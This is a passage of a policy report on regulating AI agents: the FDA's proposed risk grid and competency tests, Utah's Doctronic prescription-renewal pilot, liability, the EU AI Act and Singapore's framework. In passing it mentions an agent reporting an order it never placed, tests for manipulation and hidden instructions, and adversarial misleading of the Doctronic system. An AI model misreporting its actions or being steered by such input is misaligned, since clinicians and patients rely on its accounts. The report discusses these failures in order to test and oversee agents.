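| Aidoc's chest X-ray feature, in development | Helps interpret images and draft reports | Information, more directive if it recommends a next step | Severe if it misses an urgent finding |
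| UpDoc | Follows up with patients between visits | Supervised action | Depends on the treatment, possibly severe |
| Limbic's Unpacked | Provides therapy by phone | Hard to place, possibly close to autonomous | Usually limited, severe if it misses a suicidal caller |

Dexcom's feature may not belong on the grid, since Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature for premarket review. Dexcom's and Aidoc's features both mainly produce information, but they would be far apart on the vertical axis. A radiologist can check a draft report against the image, which gives some protection that a patient reading health advice at home would not have.

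Limbic's product is the hardest to place because the FDA's horizontal axis separates information from action, and in talking therapy the conversation is the treatment. A regulator that classed the product's calls as information would put it two grades lower than one that classed them as autonomous treatment. The grade would also depend on how much a clinician supervises the calls.

If the arteritis agent prepares a steroid order for a doctor to approve, it takes supervised action with severe possible consequences. Removing the approval gate moves its position to the right, because the agent then acts without a doctor's approval, but not upwards, because the dose is just as dangerous. Preparing a list of free ultrasound slots might not count as a device function, so the same agent could need a device review for only some of its work.

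### Examining a device like a clinician

The FDA is considering competency-based assessment, which is similar to how medical schools evaluate students. Schools cannot test a student on every patient they might meet, so they use exams, supervised practice and later reassessment. Before sale, a device would go through benchmarking, which uses standard tests without patients, and then clinical confirmation in more realistic conditions. The agency would assess the finished product as users will encounter it, including its instructions, search, filters and screen design. A high score for the underlying model would not be enough, which fits the evidence that such scores often fail to carry over to agents.

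Innolitics lists ten elements from which the agency would choose according to a device's use and risk:

| Group | Element | What the tests examine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Speed of escalation, false reassurance, needless alarms |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Manipulation, hidden instructions, drift in long chats, refusing legitimate requests |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
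| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, missed diagnoses, settling on an answer too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, units, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, pressure on the patient, automation bias |
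| Generalisability | Reliability | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, changed order of information |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy |
| Agents only | Agentic competence | Safe planning, recognising tool errors, pausing before irreversible actions |

These tests would cover several failures that an exam score misses. For instance, a maker could give an arteritis assistant the same history ten times, with the symptoms in a different order each time, and check whether it always recommends urgent treatment. Public tests have weaknesses, since a model may have been trained on the questions or the questions may have become too easy. The agency therefore asks whether independent organisations could keep hidden test sets. It would allow another LLM to grade the answers only if that LLM met the same standard of independence as a human expert.

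Clinical confirmation could take five forms, which expose patients to increasing risk:

1. Run the device on past cases.
2. Run it in shadow mode.
3. Have it deal with actors trained to play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
5. Carry out a prospective study, possibly with random assignment.

Low-risk devices might not need a prospective study. But testing an agent near the top right of the grid only on past cases and in shadow mode would leave its most important behaviour partly untested, because none of its actions would take effect.

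Whether a device passes could depend on what it is compared with. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA is considering comparing devices with a reference standard, a panel of qualified clinicians, or clinicians in ordinary practice. It also asks whether to compare some devices with the care a patient would otherwise get, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. A device that performs worse than an expert panel could still help patients who have no access to an expert. The agency also notes that it may make sense to test the clinician and the device together.

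### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device more closely once it is in use. This may be the proposal with the largest practical effect. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after any important change, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for shifts in the patients, the data or the model. The agency also asks whether software agents could do some of this supervision, and who would test those agents.

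Innolitics argues that the trade would give the FDA more evidence at lower cost. A premarket study tests one version of a device on one group of patients, often months before launch, while monitoring can detect failures nobody foresaw. The firm sells the kind of engineering this would require, but its point about timing is sound, especially if the underlying model can change.

However, monitoring detects harm only after it has reached some patients. Suppose a device handles 1,000 consultations a day and makes a serious error in one of them. If clinicians review a random 5% of consultations, the sample will include about one in 20 of these errors, so the first would take about 20 days to appear on average. To rule out an error rate that high before sale, with 95% confidence, the maker would need about 3,000 representative cases with no serious errors. At this volume, three days in shadow mode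 would supply the cases without exposing patients to the device's errors, though clinicians would still have to review every case.

The trade is therefore easier to defend for a wellness tip than for a stroke treatment. Lenz doubts that the agency will make it often. FDA guidance already allows later data to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience the device centre has been reluctant to rely on this. Lenz also thinks some of the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers.

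Makers would need a way to update devices without a new submission each time. A predetermined change control plan already allows this for changes that the maker describes in advance, along with how it will test them. This works for changes the maker controls, but a plan is harder to write for a model that another company may replace without notice. The agency asks what contracts or technical controls could help.

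The FDA also has not settled who would do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, but "that's not always happening". Large academic hospitals check such tools themselves, which small clinics may not be able to do.

### Master files for foundation models

Many device makers build on another company's foundation model (a large general-purpose model) and know little about how that company trained it. The FDA proposes voluntary master files to deal with this. The model's developer would send confidential information to the agency, and device makers could refer to it, with permission, in their own applications. Similarly, in drug regulation, a company that makes gel capsules can show the agency its ingredients without revealing them to the drug companies that buy the capsules.

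A file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different groups of patients, and the developer's promises to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

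Filing is voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose. A general-purpose developer may earn only a small part of its revenue from devices. Device makers could favour suppliers that file, but they have little leverage if the best model comes from a company that doesn't. The promise to announce updates may be the most useful part of a filing for hospitals, because device makers will then know when to test again.

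### What the paper asks about agents

The FDA asks whether agentic systems need additional tests or oversight because they act in multiple steps, use outside tools and allow fewer opportunities for human review. It does not propose separate rules for them. The agency expects some agentic systems to qualify as devices and others not to, depending on what they do, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

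The proposed agentic tests cover some of the failures seen in research. Testing whether an agent recognises tool errors could expose an agent that reports an order it never placed, provided the testers check the patient's record as well as the agent's final message. Pausing before irreversible actions is the FDA's version of an approval gate, and it would be sensible to test this with real clinicians.

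Grading functions one by one could miss harm that builds up over a whole run. A system that manages arteritis referrals, for example, might rank patients, book scans and send reminders, and each of these functions might be graded fairly low on the grid. A regulator could deal with this by assessing the whole referral service as a single function with its own possible consequences.

### Objections and public comments

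Covington points out that the FDA does not explain which generative functions count as devices, how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. The first gap matters most to a developer deciding whether to apply. It also affects the public, because the most widely used chatbots are mostly outside the rules. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

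Lenz raises the more basic problem that the FDA does not explain how to write design requirements for software whose outputs vary and which may keep changing. Makers normally use a product's design requirements to derive its acceptance criteria, which it must meet to pass a test. If an arteritis assistant recognises 96% of emergencies, for example, somebody has to justify the threshold that decides whether it passes. Comparison with ordinary clinicians could supply a threshold for diagnosis, but it would not help much with errors that clinicians rarely make, such as inventing a blood result.

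The FDA had received more than 500 comments when the regulatory affairs society RAPS reviewed them in *GenAI*, and they gave conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using both axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, since two makers could otherwise place similar devices differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of the risk.

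The Chamber argues that the law already determines a device's class and route to market, and that the grid should guide only risk management and evidence, without quietly becoming a new classification system. This is almost the opposite of what Covington's criticism implies. The Chamber's reading of the FDA's current powers is reasonable, but it leaves a maker with two risk grades that may differ and no rule for which one determines how much testing to do.

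The Chamber also objects to treating functions for patients as riskier just because a patient uses them. A tool that helps someone prepare questions for an appointment is much less dangerous than one that tells them to change a dose. But in the UK trial with members of the public, people using a model identified relevant conditions far less often than the model did alone, so the FDA has good reason to expect the user to affect the risk. For testing, the Chamber prefers task-specific measures to claims of general "competency", a term it thinks would suggest human-like ability. Most of the FDA's ten elements already describe specific abilities, so the disagreement is partly about the word "competency".

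Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of their devices because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for the model and the standard product but weaker for settings that a hospital controls. If a hospital gives an agent wider access than the maker tested, the maker's results no longer describe the system in use.

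The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, responded in October by calling for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Most versions of the grid would be consistent with that call. The AMA had been more specific in April, when its chief executive, John Whyte, asked members of Congress to require FDA review of any chatbot that diagnoses or treats mental health conditions, and to make chatbots disclose that they are machines, Medical Economics reports. Such a review requirement would apply to products like Limbic's, though Congress would have to decide whether entry into a pilot such as TEMPO counts as review.

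The disagreement over whether device law needs replacing predates the paper. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the device industry group AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new regulatory pathways. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some lawyers now question whether the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

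Formal policy may take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance later still. Meanwhile, the agency approved the first change control plans case by case, starting as early as 2020. For some time, developers may likewise learn more about generative devices from individual decisions than from any general document.

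### Europe and the United Kingdom

European device law sorts software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Rule 11 resembles the FDA's vertical axis but has no equivalent of the horizontal axis. A chatbot that advises a doctor on steroids for arteritis and an agent that orders them could both fall into class III, because a wrong decision could blind the patient. The EU AI Act adds separate duties for many of these products.

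In *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Freyer and colleagues argue that device rules in Europe and the United States fit autonomous agents poorly. The rules are designed for a stable product with a narrow purpose and a person overseeing it, while an agent may choose among many tasks and tools. For the near term, they suggest enforcement discretion, in which a regulator accepts that a product is a device but does not enforce every requirement. They also propose voluntary alternative pathways and, in the longer term, a system in which agents qualify for more autonomy in stages, as doctors do.

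The FDA cites their article, and parts of its current policy resemble their proposals. TEMPO lets companies gather evidence before authorisation, and competency-based assessment draws on medical training. Staged autonomy could suit the arteritis agent, which might start by preparing orders and later book scans by itself. The comparison with doctors is limited, though, because a supplier can replace a qualified agent's model overnight. Any qualification would then have to lapse, or at least trigger new tests.

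Great Britain's medical device regulations date from 2002 and are based on older EU directives. Those directives put much medical software in class I, where makers largely assess their own products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has said it intends to move more software into higher classes. In 2024 it opened AI Airlock, a scheme for working through regulatory problems with makers of AI devices, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

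The British approach to clinical note-taking is stricter than the American one in at least one respect. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, software that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is probably a medical device, while software that only transcribes it probably is not. According to the FDA's paper, documentation agents may not be device functions. The same scribe could therefore be a medical device in England but not in the United States.

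## Who may authorise an agent to treat patients, and who is liable

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a medical device, but the states decide who may treat patients. They license doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and can suspend those licences. An agent that renews a prescription by itself does what state law reserves for licensed people, even if the FDA has cleared the software.

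A state can treat the agent as a tool that a clinician uses under their own licence. The clinician is then responsible for what the agent does, as they would be for a form that an assistant filled in for them to sign. The state can instead give the agent limited authority of its own to carry out certain tasks without a clinician deciding each case.

Treating the agent as a tool needs no new law, and it suits an arteritis agent that prepares a steroid order for a doctor to approve. It suits an agent poorly if the agent places orders that no doctor has seen, because a doctor's name may be on the prescription even though the doctor had no chance to stop it. Giving the agent its own authority avoids pretending that a doctor made the decision, but software can't compensate a patient or lose a career, so a person or company must still be responsible for what the agent does.

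### How Utah's prescription pilot works

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system made by Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, describes the pilot as the first of its kind in the country. According to Medical Economics (2026), the state says that renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity and that delays are a major cause of missed doses.

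The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title, allows Doctronic to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. Doctronic may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, such as opioids. The list includes common blood pressure tablets and antidepressants, but also drugs that can do serious harm if a patient's condition has changed, such as the blood thinner apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. It also includes prednisolone, the steroid in the arteritis example.

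A patient first acknowledges that they are dealing with AI, then proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the photo against Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions, and refers the case to a clinician if a newer prescription has a different dose. It then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the renewal to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise a physician decides. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Each renewal cost $4 in January.

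This is a bounded task, so Doctronic's system is an AI agent in practice, although the company describes it as several agents working together. Physicians review less of its work as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, each month |

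Physicians have to approve the AI's renewals only in the first phase. Even if they found no serious errors among the 250 patients in that phase, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 83. Finding none among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases would lower that upper limit to about one in 417. The first phase also averages only 1.3 patients per drug, so the approval requirement could end for some drugs before any physician had seen the system renew them. Under the agreement, Doctronic has to measure how often physicians' decisions match the AI's, but it doesn't have to reach a minimum rate before starting the next phase.

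### What Utah waived and what it kept

Utah's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice during the pilot, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. This mixes the two approaches. The agent makes the decision and the prescription still carries a licensed clinician's name, but that clinician doesn't face the risk of professional discipline that normally gives prescribers a reason to be careful.

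Patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic is responsible for running and monitoring the service, and it must cover any claims against the AI office or the licensing division. The company must have the financial resources to run the service responsibly, but the agreement does not require malpractice insurance or set a minimum level of coverage. It also does not provide for restitution to users or civil fines, although Utah law allows such agreements to include them, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

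Utah also exempted the AI from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The company promises to log every decision point, and an injured patient's lawyer would probably need that log to show what the system asked and why it approved the drug.

A state can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves federal law in force. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law, like state law, does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA's position, which could change.

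### Early results and the medical board's objection

The early results were reassuring, but they provide little evidence about unsupervised use because the pilot was still in Phase One, with a clinician reviewing the AI's work. About three months after the launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the AI and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system, though the state judged that the system's safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users. The state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

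Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The company's application to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the system's treatment plan matched the physician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Doctronic's two chief executives were among the study's authors. The study also didn't cover prescription renewals, where the main danger is that something has changed since a doctor last saw the patient.

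On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its members argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, because the patient may have developed side effects or started an interacting drug. They added that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

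The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI makes the kind of assessment the board wanted, and that a physician still checked every renewal. The department called the board's role advisory and offered to share data on how often the AI and physicians agree.

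The physician checks address the board's concern about Phase One but not about the later phases, when patients will receive drugs before anyone reviews the decision, and possibly without any review. However, the board held the AI to a higher standard of care than many patients now get. Doctronic points out in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. An AI that asks eight groups of questions could be safer than a doctor who approves renewals from a list, but only a direct comparison would show whether it is.

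In May, Utah considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of access against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair to the company, but ordinary practice is a low standard for a system that could make the same mistake with thousands of patients.

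Utah has since widened the programme. Three pilots added in October cover refills, first prescriptions for acne, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Vaidya reports that the pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). A first prescription is a larger step than a renewal because the system cannot rely on a doctor's earlier diagnosis and choice of drug. Two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, have also signed contracts to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

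Doctronic's original 12-month term ended on 24 October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. It is unclear whether Utah granted the extension or whether the pilot has moved beyond Phase One.

### The AMA's position

The AMA has moved towards treating agents as tools. In March 2026, a resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) cited Doctronic and called for model laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care. It also sought to prohibit the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The federation is an association of boards and does not issue licences, so a state might be able to license an agent without its help.

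In June, the AMA's House of Delegates resolved that AI tools should "be used at the direction of the treating physician", according to *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026). Doctronic's system would probably not meet this standard in its later phases, because the physician who first prescribed the drug does not direct the renewal and the named prescriber may never deal with the patient. The delegates also asked the AMA to study the licensing of autonomous AI. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that, by August, the AMA had published a framework for physicians' role, stating that physicians must remain central to care.

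The AMA's October framework for agentic AI sets out the principle that agents performing clinical functions need evidence behind them and must keep performing well, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*. It puts this into practice through four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, a news report on the framework, describes the principle as a requirement to earn clinical authority through evidence, and says the questions also guide the association's approach to liability and licensing.

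Utah's agreement covers most of this in detail. It lists the drugs, the types of renewal and the cases that must go to a physician, and it makes Doctronic responsible. It is weakest on evidence, because progress from one phase to the next depends on patient numbers, with no required level of performance. The AMA's principle also implies that an agent could lose authority it had earned. Doctronic, for example, could need physician approval again whenever the company changed the model or the agreement rate fell.

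On 29 October, the AMA published a liability framework. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as a breakdown of how different parties should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI. With the arteritis agent, a different party could be responsible for each. A doctor decides to approve the steroid order, the hospital's settings let the agent place it, and a fault in the developer's software may have produced the wrong dose. If the law held only the doctor responsible, the hospital and the developer would have less reason to fix the problems they control.

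The AMA presents the framework as a call for clear accountability that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. It also represents physicians, whom patients might sue. In earlier principles, reprinted by Imaging Technology News, it sought to limit physicians' liability for using AI. In a leadership column, *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, it objected to a federal rule that could penalise doctors for relying on algorithms with discriminatory results. The objection is somewhat persuasive where a doctor cannot inspect the algorithm, but less so where the doctor could have checked its advice and didn't.

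In November, the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, which it described as a clear line between AI as a supporting tool and the practice of medicine. The policy is compatible with the October principle if evidence can expand what an agent does under a physician's direction but can never make it a physician. The policy does not clearly settle what should happen to narrower permissions like Utah's, which gives Doctronic a temporary exemption for one task rather than a medical licence.

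### Whether to license agents in stages

Freyer and colleagues propose that agents gain autonomy in stages, as doctors do in training. Those stages could lead to a licence. An agent might first pass tests on simulated patients, then work with a clinician approving every action, then work with a clinician reviewing its actions afterwards, and finally receive a licence for a narrow task. Utah's three phases already look much like this.

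Licensing an agent would make its authority to treat patients explicit. At present, a named prescriber can appear responsible for a decision that a machine made. A licensing board could define what the agent may do, require reports of harm and suspend the agent across the whole state at once. The board cannot stop a bad practice shared by hundreds of doctors that way. States already give limited prescribing powers to people who are not physicians, and Utah has extended them to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, psychologists and pharmacists, partly to relieve shortages.

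The comparison with training has limits. When a resident (a doctor in training) handles 250 renewals well, a supervisor can reasonably infer some general judgement, because the resident has also spent years learning medicine and seeing patients. An agent's good record on ordinary cases is weaker evidence of how it will handle an unusual one. A supplier can also change the agent after it qualifies. And a blind spot in the agent exposes every patient with the same problem, not just one doctor's patients.

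Agents are also difficult to discipline. The threat of losing a licence deters doctors because they would lose their income and reputation, but it can't deter software. It works only if the company faces the penalty. A licence in the agent's name could even make it easier for the company to argue that the "practitioner" was at fault.

A permit held by the company would keep most of the advantages without this problem. States already license organisations such as pharmacies and hospitals, and Utah's agreement is with Doctronic, not with its model. A permit could cover one version of the system and one list of drugs, and lapse when either changed. The AMA's policy against licensing AI as a physician would not obviously rule this out, though its demand for physician direction might. Issuing a company permit with tested stages for renewals of low-risk drugs seems more honest than naming a prescriber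 who sees none of them. There is no comparable evidence to justify removing the doctor from the decision to start steroids for suspected arteritis.

### Who could prevent one harmful renewal

Suppose the arteritis patient has recovered from the first attack and takes 40 mg of prednisolone a day. At a clinic visit, her rheumatologist tells her to halve the dose and notes this in the hospital record, but doesn't send a new prescription because she still has tablets. Three weeks later, confused about the change, she asks Doctronic for a renewal and sends a photo of the old bottle.

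Surescripts has no newer prescription, so nothing conflicts with the photo. The patient says she feels well and is taking the dose on the label. The agent renews 40 mg for 90 days. She keeps taking twice the intended dose and goes into hospital two months later with a serious infection, a known risk of high-dose steroids.

| Who | What could have prevented the harm | Why it might not have happened |
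|---|---|---|
| Rheumatologist | Sending a new prescription for 20 mg | The patient still had tablets |
| Doctronic | Asking whether anyone had changed the dose, reading the clinic record, or sending all steroid renewals to a physician | The agreed steps do not require any of these for this patient |
| Named prescriber | Ringing the clinic | In Phase Three, the prescriber may never see the case |
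| Pharmacist | Questioning another three months at a high dose | The pharmacist cannot see the clinic's note |
| Utah | Requiring access to the record, or taking steroids off the list | Other renewal services often lack the record too |

An approval gate might not have helped, because a Phase One reviewer who saw only the photo, the Surescripts result and the patient's answers would have lacked the same information as the agent. Refusing the renewal would also have been unsafe, because suddenly stopping steroids after long use can be dangerous and her arteritis could have returned. The right response was to find out the intended dose quickly, which required the record or a call to the clinic.

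Under Utah's terms, the patient could sue Doctronic. She might also sue the rheumatologist and the named prescriber, whom the state has protected from discipline but not from lawsuits. A court would have to decide whether to treat the case as malpractice, which usually depends on whether care met the professional standard, or as a product defect claim. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) warns that AI is spreading faster than liability law is developing and that the standard of care may come to include AI. Doctronic could argue that it asked more questions than many doctors do before a renewal, and the patient could reply that a system built only for renewals should ask about the most obvious change.

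If the agent were a tool under the rheumatologist's direction, as the AMA prefers, it would more likely be connected to the clinic record and could have found the new dose. After a mistake, the patient would probably claim first against the rheumatologist or the hospital and their insurers, who might then try to recover part of the payment from the developer. The patient would therefore have someone to sue who can pay. But most of the blame could fall on a doctor who approves dozens of renewals a day and, as the experiments on human review suggest, will miss some errors.

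Under a staged licence or company permit, the state could require access to the record and could pause all steroid renewals after the first report of harm. The patient's compensation would still depend on the company's ability to pay. Responsibility in this case should probably fall mostly on Doctronic, because adding one question would protect every later patient, and partly on the clinic that left an outdated prescription in place.

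Insurance matters because the $4 renewal fee is small compared with what a serious injury could cost. If each such injury led to a $500,000 payment, the fees could cover the payments only if injuries occurred in no more than one in 125,000 renewals, even if the company had no other expenses. A perfect record in the pilot's first two phases could rule out only rates above about one in 417, so an insurer could not safely set a premium from that data. A state that removes the approval gate should therefore require enough cover to pay for a rare but severe mistake.

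## Rules for agents outside medicine

An agent that pays a company's invoices or adjusts the pumps at a waterworks falls under general AI law, security standards and its industry's own rules, not medical device law or professional licensing. These rules classify systems by what people use them for, how capable the underlying model is, or what the system has the power to do. An agent can rank high on one of these and low on another, so the choice of criterion affects which systems get close oversight.

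### How the EU AI Act sorts systems and models

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement and running critical infrastructure.

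An agent's risk class under EU law depends on what it is used for, not how it is designed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares nine kinds of agent, most of which are a language model that calls tools. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes has only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. An agent that processes invoices is usually not high-risk, but it becomes so if it also judges whether someone can repay a loan.

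The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, based on their capability. The developer of any such model must document it, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations (a rough measure of capability) or designated by the European Commission. Their developers must also evaluate them, test them against attack, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it considers whether to designate the model.

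An agent built on another company's model therefore falls under two sets of rules, one for the model's developer and one for the agent's supplier. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, the supplier becomes a model developer only if it retrains the model using more than a third of the computing originally used to train it, so adding tools is not enough.

### When the high-risk duties apply

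The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them by more than a year for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
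| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

A system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A supplier could therefore sell a recruitment agent to private companies in November 2027 and avoid the duties until its design changed significantly. Suppliers often replace an agent's underlying model, so whether the duties apply will often depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

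The July regulation also names agentic AI in its list of codes for the kinds of AI that independent assessors may be qualified to examine. One code covers generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models. Another covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI". An agent built on an LLM seems to fit both codes, which could leave a supplier unsure which assessor to approach.

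### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The supplier can build the measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There may be exceptions for policing and border control.

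The right to disregard an output is enough oversight when an LLM writes a draft, but not when an agent has already sent a payment. For irreversible actions, a supplier could hardly comply with Article 14 without an approval gate, although the article does not mention one.

Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is probably the weakest requirement, since physicians trained to evaluate an LLM's output still did worse when its advice was flawed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on suppliers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

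According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines do not let a supplier take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, because human involvement cannot change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it. The FDA's proposed grid, by contrast, ranks a device that acts under a clinician's supervision below one that acts alone. The European approach stops suppliers from escaping the high-risk duties by adding an approval button that people click without checking. But it also gives suppliers less reason to build good human review if they could avoid the high-risk class in some other way.

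### Where an agent with many uses falls

An office agent with browser and email access could both summarise meetings and rank job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the classification on how the supplier presents the product. If the supplier offers the agent for general use and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's purpose and classify it as high-risk. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

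A disclaimer alone does not keep an agent out of the high-risk category. For example, an agent whose terms of service forbid recruitment is still high-risk if an advertisement shows it ranking applicants. The draft dates from May and is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Nannini and colleagues therefore advise companies that build general-purpose agent platforms either to block high-risk uses by contract and by technical means, or to design for the most demanding use they can foresee. Blocking is hard to do well, because an agent that can read documents and write a ranked list can rank people as easily as it ranks suppliers.

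Customers can also change an agent's classification. An organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the supplier's duties for it. Repurposing older software usually required a development project, but an agent may need only a one-sentence instruction. If a bank employee tells an AI office assistant to sort loan applicants by how likely they are to repay, the bank could become the legal supplier of a high-risk system without its lawyers knowing.

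For this reason, Nannini and colleagues tell suppliers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and everyone it affects. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework for AI agents starts from the agent's actions. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), presented it in January as the first comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance that asks organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people accountable for the agent, apply technical controls and prepare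 its users.

The framework separates how bad a failure would be from how likely it is. Failures are worse if the agent works where errors cause serious harm, handles sensitive data, can change records or takes actions that are hard to reverse. They are more likely if the agent chooses its own steps, has a complex task, reads untrusted material or works with many other agents.

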